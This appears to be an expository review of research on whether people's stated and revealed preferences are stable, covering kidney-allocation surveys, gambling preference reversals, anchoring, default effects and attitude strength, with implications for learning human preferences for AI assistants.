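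Boerstler and colleagues had found something similar in two smaller studies, with 19 and 52 people in the analyses and up to ten sessions in two weeks. People gave their usual answer about 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but 86 to 88% of the time on the pairs that divided people in the larger study. Only 5 of those 52 people answered every repeated pair the same way each time. Misclicks probably explain little of this, because people had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in under 2% of cases.

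### Whether the way of choosing changed

A person can give steady answers to six pairs while changing how she decides about patients in general. To look for this, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The model gives every feature a weight and predicts which patient the person will choose. They then compared the predictions of two sessions' models on 10,000 random pairs:

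model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two models agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew.

A model built from 60 answers only approximates how a person chooses, so some disagreement between sessions comes from the modelling. Boerstler and colleagues measured how much by simulating people who always followed a fixed list of rules (longest wait first, then more dependents, and so on). Models trained on different sessions from the same simulated person agreed on only about 89% of pairs. For real people the figure was about 80%, so roughly half of the apparent change in how they chose may be an artefact of the modelling. More surprisingly, models of two different people agreed on about 73% of pairs,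 only a little less than models of the same person from different sessions.

Keswani and colleagues split their participants at the median on each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models across sessions | People | How they chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | Few features, and fewer as the sessions went on |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | More features at first, then fewer |
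| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Many features throughout |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | The most features, with shifting weights |

The steadier people were also easier to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the bottom group than for the top one. For a language model trained on everybody's choices together, the gap was 5 points. In the bottom group, predictions also got worse with time in three of four tests. Someone who always picks whoever has waited longest is easy to predict whether or not she has ever asked herself why waiting should decide it, so a designer can't conclude from predictability alone that the top group has the real preferences.

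### Conviction, an easy case or a simple rule

The researchers also ran a regression and found that each of three factors was associated with lower response stability when the other two were held fixed.

Stability depended partly on how hard the pair was to choose between. Keswani and colleagues used each participant's feature weights to score both patients, and counted a pair as harder the closer the two scores were. Stability fell by about 4 percentage points for each unit by which the gap narrowed. Under their choice model, a person picks the favoured patient 88% of the time when the gap is two units, and is equally likely to pick either when it is zero. Boerstler and colleagues also found that people wavered more on close calls. The number of differences did not seem to matter much, because one pair that differed on five features got 99% stability while three others that differed on five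 got 86 to 88%.

Stability was also lower for people who spread their weight over more features. Entropy measures this spread. It is low when one feature dominates and high when many count equally. Going from two equally weighted features to four raises entropy by 0.69, which predicts a drop in stability of about 8 points, given the coefficient of −0.117.

Finally, people's choices were less stable when they took longer to answer. The researchers rescaled each person's response times from 0 for their fastest answer to 1 for their slowest, and the coefficient was −0.081. Stability was therefore about 8 points lower for a person's slowest answers than for their fastest, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker.

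These results are hard to reconcile with the view that consistency is a sign of thought. On Zaller and Feldman's account, a person who averages over more considerations should answer more consistently. But this holds only when the considerations lean one way. If they are evenly balanced, a person who weighs nine of them will be no more consistent than a person who weighs one. A person who looks only at time on the waiting list will make the same choice every time, because the number of years shown on the screen doesn't change.

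These results don't show that thinking makes people inconsistent. A model fitted to random answers would give small, meaningless weights to all eight features, so someone answering at random would appear to be weighing everything. Some people in the bottom group may have answered this way, since they were faster than the other group with unsteady answers. Response time is also a poor measure of reflection, because hard choices take longer. In Boerstler's larger study, answers that departed from a person's usual choice on the divisive pairs took 11 to 14 seconds on average, compared with 9 or 10 for the rest. The regression adjusts for difficulty, but only to the extent that a simple weighted sum captures it.

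Steady answers to the easy pairs reveal little about a person's convictions, since almost any way of choosing would produce them. Steady answers to the hard pairs look like better evidence, though a person can give those because she could not decide. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people and gave them two of the pairs that had made Boerstler's participants waver. One, "in a spot of indecisiveness", chose by the number of years the patient would gain. Another felt that the pros and cons cancelled out and chose whoever had waited longest. A third settled on a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." If these people used the same tie-breaker every time, each would score a perfect 1 on that pair.

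Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, treat this as a general fault of forced choices. A person must choose even when she is torn between saving her mother and saving a thousand strangers, or doesn't care which of two worthless objects survives. She may consult one priority and ignore the rest, or pick at random, and the record of her choices will not show that she was undecided. They recommend letting people report indecision. Conversely, Boerstler and colleagues note that someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently on different days without changing her view. She may firmly believe that the two have equal claims and still get a low stability score.

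Suppose a person who weighs everything afresh gives her usual answer to a hard pair 86% of the time, and a person who uses a tie-breaker does so 99% of the time. The first will give ten identical answers about 22% of the time and the second about 90%. Ten identical answers would then favour the tie-breaker explanation by about 4 to 1.

A simple rule can also be a conviction. Someone might think for years about fairness in medicine and conclude that only the length of life gained should count. One result hints that this was not typical of the steady choosers. When Keswani and colleagues asked those who finished all five sessions how much each feature had influenced them, the groups with steadier answers named more features than their choices seemed to use. But the result was borderline, and the groups did not differ when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words. We cannot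 tell from the choices whether a person endorses her rule. Someone would have to ask her why she uses it, and whether she would still accept it if it gave the kidney to a patient she thinks should not get it.

### A change of mind or noise

Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes in moral preference from arbitrary ones. An AI system meant to represent a person should follow a change if she has reflected, learned from seeing more cases, or come to hold a new value, but not if she answers differently because she is tired or distracted.

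The distinction is sensible but hard to draw from a list of choices. The people with steadier answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered most to them, or getting tired and taking shortcuts. Either would produce the same choices, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers need to know people's reasons as well.

Response stability also ignores the order of the answers, which is a useful clue. A participant who chooses patient A in all six presentations of a pair over three sessions, then B in all four presentations over the next two, scores 0.6. So does a participant who gives six As and four Bs in random order. The first pattern looks much more like a change of mind, but a tired participant who adopted a shortcut in the fourth session and kept it in the fifth could also produce it.

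Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested directly whether reasons were behind such changes. Participants read six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five and rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do it. They rated the same dilemmas three times, 6 to 8 days apart, with new names for the characters after the first wave. Between the first two waves, 8 to 20% of the 288 participants switched sides, depending on the dilemma, with an average of 14%. The average switch covered 3.6 points, which is more than a slight shift across the midpoint.

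A change made for reasons should last, but Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that the odds of switching between the second and third waves were about five times higher for people who had already switched once than for those who had not. If reasons cause the changes, open-minded and reflective people should also switch more often, but tests of these traits predicted little of the switching. Only about 19% of the switches came from people who said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about a dilemma.

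None of the three tests is decisive, because people are often wrong about why they changed their minds, one of the personality scales was unreliable, and some lasting changes could be hidden among many temporary ones. Still, all three point the same way, so most of the switching was probably noise. Reasons seem to affect people's views more when someone asks for them. In the kidney interviews, 4 of the 20 people changed their view about a feature while explaining it. One had said that working hours should not matter, then decided while talking through a pair that they were a sign of the patient's quality of life.

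The same problem affects the ratings of chatbot answers that companies use to train chatbots. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of these ratings do not express a real preference, and propose using consistency checks to find the ones that do. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from one dataset, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The kidney results suggest that such a filter could drop people who weigh many considerations and keep those who look at only one. Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look reliable while measuring the wrong thing.

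Preferences about an assistant's answers may be no more stable than preferences about imaginary patients. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of assistant responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They favoured the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they favoured it again in 17 of 29 cases.

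## Stable answers that contradict each other

In the kidney surveys, some people wavered on a single question. People can also answer every question steadily and still contradict themselves when asked about the same preference in two ways. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) had students choose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately. Sarah Lichtenstein then interviewed some of the students, and the two researchers made available the transcript of one interview, with a male student who had judged these two bets three times.

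| | Could win | Could lose | Times he chose it | His bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 1600 points (chance 11/36) | 150 points (chance 25/36) | 0 of 3 | 500, 650, 550 |
| Bet B | 400 points (chance 35/36) | 100 points (chance 1/36) | 3 of 3 | 400, 400, 400 |

The expected value of a bet is what it would pay on average over many plays:

Bet A: (11 × 1600 − 25 × 150) / 36 = 13,850 / 36, or about 385 points

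Bet B: (35 × 400 − 1 × 100) / 36 = 13,900 / 36, or about 386 points

Bets A and B are worth almost the same on average. The student's bid for each was the lowest price at which he would sell the right to play it. He always preferred to play B, but his bid for A was always higher.

Both answers look solid if judged by repetition alone, although the third round was not an independent retest. Before that round, the experimenter reminded each student of his first two answers and invited him to reconsider. But the two answers can't express a single ranking of the bets, because someone who values A more should also choose it. This is a preference reversal, in which a person favours a different option when the question is put in a different but equivalent form.

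When Lichtenstein pointed this out, the student found it "kind of strange" but had "no qualms". He would take B every time because he was almost sure to win. He had bid only 400 for it because it could never pay more than that.

Lichtenstein then showed the student how she could take his points. He would pay her 550 for A, the value he had given it, gladly swap it for B, which he preferred, and sell B back to her for 401. He would end up with no bet and 149 fewer points, and she could start again. The student saw the problem at once and thought he might change something, probably the 550. But to remove the contradiction that way, he would have to lower it to 399 or less. He said he would do that "just to make myself look rational", because he wouldn't really sell A for that. He wouldn't be happier playing A either, and Lichtenstein gave up trying to persuade him.

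He had now considered both answers and still could not honestly give up either. The interview showed a slight difference between them that three repetitions had not. He said he would look at the price of A again first, and although he also considered choosing A instead, he came back to B.

Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students in all. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three only after seeing how they could lose points, and two refused to change any. Some of the nine may have worked out what they really preferred, and others may have given in to a persistent experimenter. If this student had agreed to 399, his answers would have become consistent without including a price he believed in.

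### How common reversals are

Each pair had a safer bet, with a high chance of a modest win, and a riskier bet, with a lower chance of a large win. The table shows the share of choices that the person's own bids later contradicted.

| Experiment | People | Chose the safer bet, bid more for the riskier | Chose the riskier bet, bid more for the safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary bets, selling prices | 173 | 83% | 6% |
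| Imaginary bets, buying prices | 66 | 51% | 27% |
| Real bets, selling prices | 14 | 56% | 11% |

Indifference doesn't explain the reversals, because people in the first experiment rated their preference for the bet they chose as just as strong when they reversed as when they didn't. Simple carelessness doesn't explain them either. Lichtenstein and Slovic fitted a model in which each person has one ranking and sometimes misreports it. Under that model, the two kinds of contradiction should have been about equally common in their data, but they weren't.

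In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit this work as applied to economics. They expected stronger incentives and stricter controls to remove or at least shrink the effect, but it persisted. Researchers have since reduced it in some settings. For example, Collins and James (2015) credit a 1996 experiment by James Cox and David Grether with lowering the rate of reversals.

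### Two procedures or one noisy preference

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people process a bet differently depending on how they have to respond. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win, which is already in money, and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds and losses count for more.

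The student's explanation fits this well. He defended 550 by saying he had about a one in three chance of winning, and a third of 1600 is 533. He had left out the 150 points he would probably lose. The second experiment provides broader evidence from 49 pairs of bets. When the riskier bet threatened a larger loss than the safer one, more people chose the safer bet, but their bids hardly changed. A relatively larger prize on the riskier bet led more people to bid higher for it but hardly affected their choices.

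Another possibility is that people choose partly at random. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) show in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* how this can produce one contradiction more often than its opposite. Suppose everyone in a group values both bets at the same sure sum but is more erratic about the riskier one, and they are offered a somewhat higher sum. Each person might choose the riskier bet over the sum 27% of the time, the sum over the safer bet 93% of the time, and the safer bet over the riskier one half the time. About 12.6% of them (0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5) would make all three choices, which form a circle. Only about 2.6% (0.73 × 0.07 × 0.5) would make the three opposite choices, which also form a circle. A researcher could mistake this difference for a systematic contradiction, though everyone's underlying preferences are consistent.

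Loomes and Pogrebna then tested how much of the effect such noise explains. They had 101 people choose between a 30% chance of £40 and each of nine sure sums from £4 to £12, and repeated each choice four times. They did the same with a 70% chance of £15. The more often a person chose a bet over the sure sums, the higher the value Loomes and Pogrebna inferred that person placed on it. These inferred values contradicted the person's usual choice between the two bets in only 10 of the 101 cases. But when they asked the same people for values more directly, they found a strong pattern of reversals in the usual direction.

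Random choice may therefore account for a few reversals, but most come from asking people to name a price. The experiment also shows how a third form of the question can help when two disagree. Choices against sure sums produce money values, as stated prices do, yet they agreed with the direct choices, so only the stated prices differed. That is a reason to distrust the 550, but it doesn't show that the student endorsed his taste for near-certain wins.

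### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

Answers to related questions can also fit together without coming from an earlier preference. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then asked for the most each student would pay. For a cordless keyboard, students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball. The students priced the products in a sensible order, even though an irrelevant number influenced how much they offered.

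An irrelevant number used in this way is called an anchor. In another experiment, 132 people heard an unpleasant 30-second sound. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Afterwards they named their own price for listening to it for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, three times for each length. Prices averaged about 40 cents after the low anchor and 60 cents after the high one, and the gap did not close over the nine rounds. People also asked for more money when the sound lasted longer. One person's nine prices would therefore look stable and reasonable, and the anchor's effect can be seen only by comparing the two groups.

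The first anchor mattered most. In a smaller experiment with three different sounds, one group considered 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order and another considered them in reverse. By the last sound both groups had considered all three amounts, but those who began with 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average and those who began with 90 asked for 63. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, settle on one for whatever reason, and make later answers fit it. They point out that someone who remembered all her earlier choices and made later ones consistent with them would never contradict herself, even if she had no preference to begin with.

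A different form of question helped here too. After one of the experiments with sounds, 90 students ranked the sound against other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. The anchor had changed the prices they gave but had no detectable effect on these rankings. They may have had a real view about how unpleasant the sound was without having one about its price in dollars. But an anchor in minutes also changed how long people would listen to the sound to avoid drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade, so the problem isn't confined to money.

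Later replications were mixed. *Anchoring and Cognitive Ability* (Bergman and colleagues, 2010) again found that an arbitrary number changed what people would pay, though less so for people who scored higher on a cognitive test. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found only weak effects for ordinary goods and lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the experiment with the unpleasant sound and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The threefold gap in keyboard prices is therefore a poor guide to how much of an ordinary valuation is arbitrary. The weaker results don't affect the logical point that a series of orderly answers can preserve an accidental first one.

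Practice can stabilise preferences for better reasons. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) found that making and repeating choices made people's preferences steadier. In their first study, preferences settled fastest when early choices forced people to trade off the loudness and length of a noise against the reward for hearing it. Those people may have been learning what mattered to them. A steady answer after practice could come from such learning or from loyalty to the first answer.

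### People who choose the same way under both framings

When the form of a question changes some people's answers, the people whose answers stay the same may reveal more about what they want. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) presents a method based on this idea that works even when researchers see each person choose only once.

Suppose an internet company wants to use its customers' data. When customers have to opt in, 40% allow it. When the company uses the data unless they opt out, 65% allow it. On Goldin and Reck's assumptions, the customers divide as follows:

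- 40% would allow it under either policy, since they do so even when they have to opt in.
- 35% would refuse under either policy, since they do so even when they have to opt out.
- 25% would go along with whichever option is the default.

The consistent choosers make up 75% of customers, and about 53% of them (0.40 / 0.75) prefer to share their data. The method requires four assumptions. The default must not change what people prefer. The customers who face each default must not differ systematically, as when the company assigns defaults at random. The default must never push anyone toward the other option, so nobody shares data only when sharing is not the default. People who choose the same way under both policies must be choosing what they prefer.

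Goldin and Reck applied this to a company pension plan. About 49% of new employees joined when they had to opt in, and 86% when they had to opt out. This implies that 63% were consistent, meaning they would make the same choice either way, and 78% of the consistent employees preferred to join. But groups with a larger share of consistent employees also tended to have a larger share who preferred to join, so the consistent employees were probably not typical. Without further assumptions, the share of all employees who preferred to join could be anywhere from 49% to 86%.

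Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment shows that counting only consistent answers can mislead. Choices and bids agreed for about 54% of the pairs, and 84% of those favoured the riskier bet. Yet people chose the safer bet in 51% of all pairs. Bidding favours the riskier bet so strongly that few people who chose the safer bet also bid more for it. Counting only consistent answers doesn't show what people prefer when their choices and bids disagree, which happened in nearly half of the pairs.

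The last assumption matters most for endorsement. Goldin and Reck note that it fails when a bias affects people the same way under every framing. For example, an employee might refuse the pension under both policies because he can never resist having the money now, even though he wishes he could. He would be choosing consistently without endorsing his choice.

### What people say they want and what they rate highly

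People who use AI assistants also express preferences both by describing what they want and by rating what they get. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared the two for 1,396 people. Each person rated how important it was that an AI system be factual, creative, safe and so on. They then held several conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the person scored each answer from 1 to 100.

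Length, which the survey hadn't mentioned, had the strongest link to the scores. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for other features and for which model wrote it. When Chen and colleagues measured attributes by features of the text, such as the density of numbers and names as a stand-in for factuality, they found no reliable match on average between people's stated priorities and their scores. But people who gave an attribute high priority did give higher scores to models that other participants perceived as strong on it.

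This contradiction is less clear than the bettor's. "How important are facts to you?" and "How good is this answer?" are different questions, and participants tended to perceive longer answers as more factual. Someone could sincerely want facts, rate longer answers higher because they seem more factual, and be surprised to learn that she had favored length.

Her explanations might not reveal it either. People gave fairly consistent reasons for their choices, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76 between two halves of a person's conversations. Those reasons closely matched how people perceived the answers but were only weakly related to measured features such as length. So a user could sincerely say in every session that she picked the most factual answer, and her explanation could still be incomplete.

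People who had specifically asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later, but their relative priorities among the survey's broad attributes did not predict that weight. The conversations date from late 2023. Each person stated their priorities only once, so the study can't show whether those priorities would have recurred.

### Agreement when the question pushes the other way

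Repeating a question in the same form leaves that form's influence in place. The student would probably have kept bidding more than 400 for A however often Lichtenstein asked. Asking in a different form changes the influence, and if the answer stays the same, how much we learn from that depends on which answer the new form encourages.

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, people who chose the riskier bet also bid more for it 94% of the time. Bidding favours riskier bets anyway, so that agreement is weak evidence that they really ranked it higher. People who chose the safer bet bid more for it only 17% of the time, so agreement between their choice and bid is stronger evidence. As an invented example, suppose people who really rank the safer bet higher bid more for it 60% of the time, and people who favour it only when choosing do so 10% of the time. A higher bid for the safer bet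 then multiplies the odds that someone really ranks it higher by 6. If both groups choose the safer bet equally often, seeing someone choose it ten more times doesn't change those odds.

The user who asks for blunt criticism could take a similar test. The assistant could show her a blunt and a gentle set of comments on the same page, with the same advice in each and the gentle set already selected. If she switches to the blunt set, the default can't explain her choice. The test works best if nobody reminds her of her ten earlier requests, since she might then choose bluntness just to match them. Passing would show only that her preference doesn't depend on how the assistant asks, and the user whose parent ridiculed every effort might pass too.

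## Strong attitudes formed by thinking and strong attitudes kept by avoiding it

Some people would ask for blunt criticism no matter how an assistant worded the question. One may have weighed the case for gentler comments and rejected it, while another may never have let anyone make that case. Both can be very hard to persuade. Psychologists who study attitude strength have studied both kinds of people, mostly using opinions about politics and consumer products.

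### What strength is and what predicts it

The durability of a strong attitude includes both persistence (lasting when nobody challenges it) and resistance (surviving an attack). *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* (2014), a review of research on certainty, points out that two attitudes can persist equally well for a while but hold up very differently once someone argues against them.

Tormala and Rucker give an extreme case from the psychologist William McGuire's work in the 1960s. McGuire studied beliefs that almost everyone shares, such as that people should brush their teeth every day. People endorsed these beliefs emphatically but were easy to argue out of them because they had no practice in defending them. A survey panel would probably have recorded the same beliefs as perfectly steady, without showing how easily an argument could change them. Ten sessions in which an assistant simply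 does what the user asks also don't show whether the user's preference would survive an argument.

Durability and impact define strength. Researchers have also identified features of an attitude that predict strength, and the main ones would look like this in a user who wants blunt criticism:

| Feature | What it means for this user |
|---|---|
| Certainty | She is sure that she is right to want it |
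| Importance | She cares a lot about getting it |
| Accessibility | The preference comes to mind as soon as she opens a draft |
| Knowledge | She knows a lot about how writers respond to feedback |
| Low ambivalence | She doesn't feel torn between bluntness and kindness |
| Moral conviction | She thinks soft criticism is dishonest and therefore wrong |
| Elaboration | She has thought carefully about the merits of bluntness |

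Only elaboration is directly about reflection, and the other features can arise with little reflection. Merely repeating an opinion makes it more accessible. In an experiment that Tormala and Rucker describe, people imagined and drew either being in a car accident or having a disappointing holiday. Those who drew the accident then rated traffic safety as more important than the others did. People also feel more knowledgeable when they have access to the internet, regardless of what they know.

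If all these features measured one underlying quantity, a researcher could use certainty or importance as a stand-in for elaboration. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008), in *Emerging perspectives on the structure and function of attitude strength*, show how the same data seemed to support both sides of the debate over whether they do. In 1998, Penny Visser studied attitudes to capital punishment and abortion. She first used exploratory factor analysis, which groups features by how they correlate. Importance, knowledge and elaboration formed one group, and certainty fell into another. She then used confirmatory factor analysis to test whether importance and knowledge could measure the same thing. On the index of misfit she used, a score of 0.06 or less is acceptable. The model that treated importance and knowledge as one quantity scored 0.37 for capital punishment and 0.39 for abortion, while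 a model that separated them scored 0.03 and 0.06.

Eaton and colleagues argue that it is more useful to ask whether features of attitude strength have the same causes and effects, which importance and certainty do not. In one set of studies, people who were certain of a policy view were less willing to accept any candidate other than their favourite, but how important the view was to them made no difference. Certainty and importance both predicted whether people said they would vote, but only importance predicted whether they voted. Eaton and colleagues conclude that "attitude strength" covers several outcomes that people reach in different ways.

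The features can still go together closely on a given topic. For example, *Understanding When Similarity-Induced Affective Attraction Predicts Willingness to Affiliate* averaged properties such as confidence and a basis in personal values into one score because they were so highly correlated. The combined score is convenient for prediction, but it can't show whether a person's strong attitude came from thought.

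Conner, Wilding and Norman (2022), in *Testing predictors of attitude strength as determinants of attitude stability*, compared eight predictors in the same people. From December 2020, they surveyed 477 British adults three times, a month apart, about measures against COVID-19 such as wearing a face covering. Importance was the best predictor of strength overall. Elaboration was the only one of the eight that failed to predict stability when tested alone.

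This result suggests that stable preferences may not usually be considered ones, but it has limits. Conner and colleagues relied on questionnaires, and people may be poor judges of how much they have thought about something. By that winter, almost everyone had probably given face coverings some thought, so the study may have had little variation in thinking to detect.

### Thinking more about a message

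The classic evidence that thinking makes an attitude last comes from the psychologists Curtis Haugtvedt and Richard Petty. In 1992 they compared people high and low in need for cognition, the tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. *The effect of Need for Cognition on the stability of prejudiced attitudes* (Cárdaba, Briñol and colleagues, 2013) describes one of their experiments, in which an advertisement for a new consumer product persuaded both groups equally, but the new attitude faded less over the next two days in people who enjoyed thinking. In another experiment, participants received a persuasive message about a food additive and then an opposing one, and people who enjoyed thinking gave up less of the attitude they had just formed.

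This design is useful because both groups started with the same attitudes, so nobody could have told from the first ratings who had worked through the arguments and who had relied on a simple cue, such as a trustworthy source. According to the theory behind the experiments, people who worked through the arguments have connected their conclusion to their other beliefs and have something to say when challenged, while people who relied on a cue have little to support theirs.

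Cárdaba and colleagues repeated the persistence test on a more serious topic with 76 students in Madrid. Some read a message in favour of South American immigrants. It contained seven strong arguments and cues that required no thought, such as prestigious sources and a title that gave away the conclusion. The others read about swipe cards at the university. Immediately afterwards, students who had read the immigration message rated the immigrants at about 6.1 on a nine-point scale, compared with about 5.0 among the others, and need for cognition made no significant difference to the message's effect. Two days later, the effect remained among students who were relatively high in need for cognition but was no longer detectable among those who were relatively low.

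Both studies compared types of people rather than assigning anyone to think more, so something else about people who enjoy thinking, such as a better memory for arguments, could explain the results. Two days is also short compared with months of using an assistant. The second analysis included only about 60 of the Madrid students.

DeAngelis (2012), in *Attitude-Relevant Thought, Attitude Certainty, and Resistance to Persuasion*, avoided the first problem by randomly assigning people to think about either the attitude topic or something unrelated. Thinking about the topic did not make people more certain, and certainty did not affect how far an opposing message moved them a week later. DeAngelis also noted that researchers often asserted the link between certainty and resistance but rarely tested it directly. Careful thought still seems likely to help attitudes last, but the evidence is weaker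 than the claim's popularity suggests.

Elaboration also doesn't amount to reflective endorsement. The students in Madrid considered arguments about immigration, but nobody asked them whether they endorsed their own attitudes.

### Being sure

A user is more likely to tell an assistant that she is sure than to list the reasons she has considered. Certainty is the judgement that one's own attitude is correct, and people can reach it in several ways. In 2008 Jamie Barden and Richard Petty found that people were more certain when they believed they had thought hard, even after accounting for how hard they had actually thought. A user who says "I've given this a lot of thought" may therefore feel sure because she believes it, even if it isn't true.

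It is less clear whether this belief also makes an attitude harder to change. *Thinking Hard or Hardly Thinking?* (Lindenberger, 2025) reports two experiments that varied actual and perceived thinking separately and then exposed people to an opposing message. Neither actual nor perceived thinking had a clear effect on resistance to the message. Lindenberger suggests that the manipulations may have been too weak, so the experiments don't rule out an effect.

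People also draw conclusions about their attitudes from how well they have defended them. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* describes an experiment in which Zakary Tormala and Petty asked everyone to argue against the same message, but told some of them that it was strong and others that it was weak. Nobody was persuaded, and those who thought they had resisted a strong message became more certain of their original view. It is sensible to be more confident in a view that has survived a good argument, but these people had resisted the same message as everyone else and had only been told that it was strong.

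Certainty does not always make an attitude more durable either. In *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty*, Clarkson, Tormala and Rucker (2008) compared one-sided attitudes, which were wholly positive or wholly negative, with mixed ones. Across three experiments, raising people's certainty made one-sided attitudes more resistant to persuasion and mixed attitudes less resistant. They concluded that certainty amplifies an attitude's existing tendencies.

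A person can be certain and ambivalent at once, for example quite sure that chocolate cake tastes wonderful and equally sure that it has too many calories. Similarly, a user might be convinced both that blunt comments improve her work and that they ruin her week. The more convinced she is of both, the easier it may be to talk her out of asking for them.

Luttrell, Petty and Briñol found a related pattern outside the laboratory in *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*. Among registered Florida voters, certainty and ambivalence interacted to predict the stability of attitudes towards abortion, so the effect of each depended on the other. This may be why earlier studies of certainty or ambivalence alone had mixed results. To predict whether a user would ask again, an assistant would need to record how ambivalent she was as well as how sure.

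### Keeping a view by not reopening it

Some people hold on to an answer because having one is a relief. The psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster called this motive the need for closure, a desire for any definite answer rather than confusion or ambiguity. In a 1996 review, they wrote that it tends to make people "seize" on an early answer and then "freeze" on it.

These tendencies imply that the same person should be easy to persuade before she has a view and hard to persuade afterwards. In 1993, Kruglanski, Webster and Adena Klem reported experiments in which pairs of people discussed a legal case. Noise in the room, which makes further thought unpleasant, made people more open to their partner's opinion if they had no information to base their own on, and more resistant if they did.

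A user with a high need for closure might accept the first style of feedback the assistant offers and then ask for it for years. From the second session on, her requests would be at least as consistent as those of someone who had compared several styles.

Moral conviction is harder to classify. The psychologist Linda Skitka uses the term for a person's sense that an attitude rests on what is objectively right or wrong. Tormala and Rucker report that attitudes held with more moral conviction are more resistant to persuasion, last longer and have more influence on behaviour. Simply believing that an attitude is moral can produce some of these effects. In a 2016 experiment they describe, researchers falsely told some people that their attitudes were based on morality and others that theirs were based on tradition. Attitudes predicted intentions better among people led to believe their attitudes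 were based on morality.

*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) reviews evidence that people with strong moral convictions may refuse to look for information that could correct them, and may be dogmatic whether or not they are right. It also notes that the same convictions give people the courage to oppose injustice even when they suffer for it. It would be strange to treat moral conviction as evidence against endorsement, since people's moral views are often the ones they endorse most firmly.

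People with moral convictions can also be persuaded by argument. In a 2019 study that Tormala and Rucker describe, people read a message against recycling. Those whose attitudes had a moral basis were more persuaded by a moral argument than by a practical one. Someone who ignores five practical objections may not have heard the kind of objection that matters to her.

Some people may keep a view because they are worse at noticing their own mistakes. Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, tested this with a task in which nobody had a stake. In each of 60 trials, participants judged which of two flickering patches had more dots, then rated their confidence. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that participants would answer correctly about 71% of the time.

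People who gave more dogmatic answers to political questionnaires judged the dots as accurately as others and were not significantly more confident overall, but their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. In a second task, participants saw more dots after each choice. Dogmatic people's confidence rose about as much as other people's when the new dots supported their choice, but fell less when the dots contradicted it.

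Rollwage and colleagues found this in one sample of 381 Americans and again in another of 417. Each measure explained only about 1% of the variation in dogmatism, so nobody could use such a test to identify an individual closed-minded user. But the results suggest that resistance to correction isn't always a deliberate defence of something a person cares about.

*Contested science* reports a similar pattern in how people interpreted scientific evidence about nanotechnology, a subject on which they had prior opinions. When the evidence favoured the technology, prior beliefs were much more strongly related to how people interpreted it among those whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy (slope 0.35) than among those whose confidence was a good guide (0.09).

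### Reasonable resistance and biased thought

A person can resist an argument without being closed-minded. Suppose a user is 95% sure that blunt comments are best for her, which is odds of 19 to 1. If she hears a weak argument against them that multiplies the odds by 0.8, her odds fall to 15.2 to 1, and she should still be about 94% sure. A strong argument might instead multiply the original odds by 0.05, which would lower them to 0.95 to 1, and she should then be only about 49% sure.

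A reasonable person with a strong view would therefore barely react to the weak argument. An assistant that had offered her only weak arguments would have no grounds for calling her stubborn. Paying less attention to opposing evidence can even be useful. *Confirmation bias is adaptive when coupled with efficient metacognition* uses simulations to argue that this selectivity does less harm to decision-makers that can recognise their own mistakes, because they lose confidence after making one and become more open to new information. Those that can't are more likely to become entrenched.

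People can think hard about something and still be biased. Tormala and Rucker describe an experiment in which people read a message about a new brand of pen, some of them in a happy mood. People who expected to make a decision about the pen soon had more reason to think about the message, and they thought about it more. Being happy brought more positive thoughts to mind, which improved their opinion of the pen. People with less reason to think simply took their good mood as a sign that they liked it.

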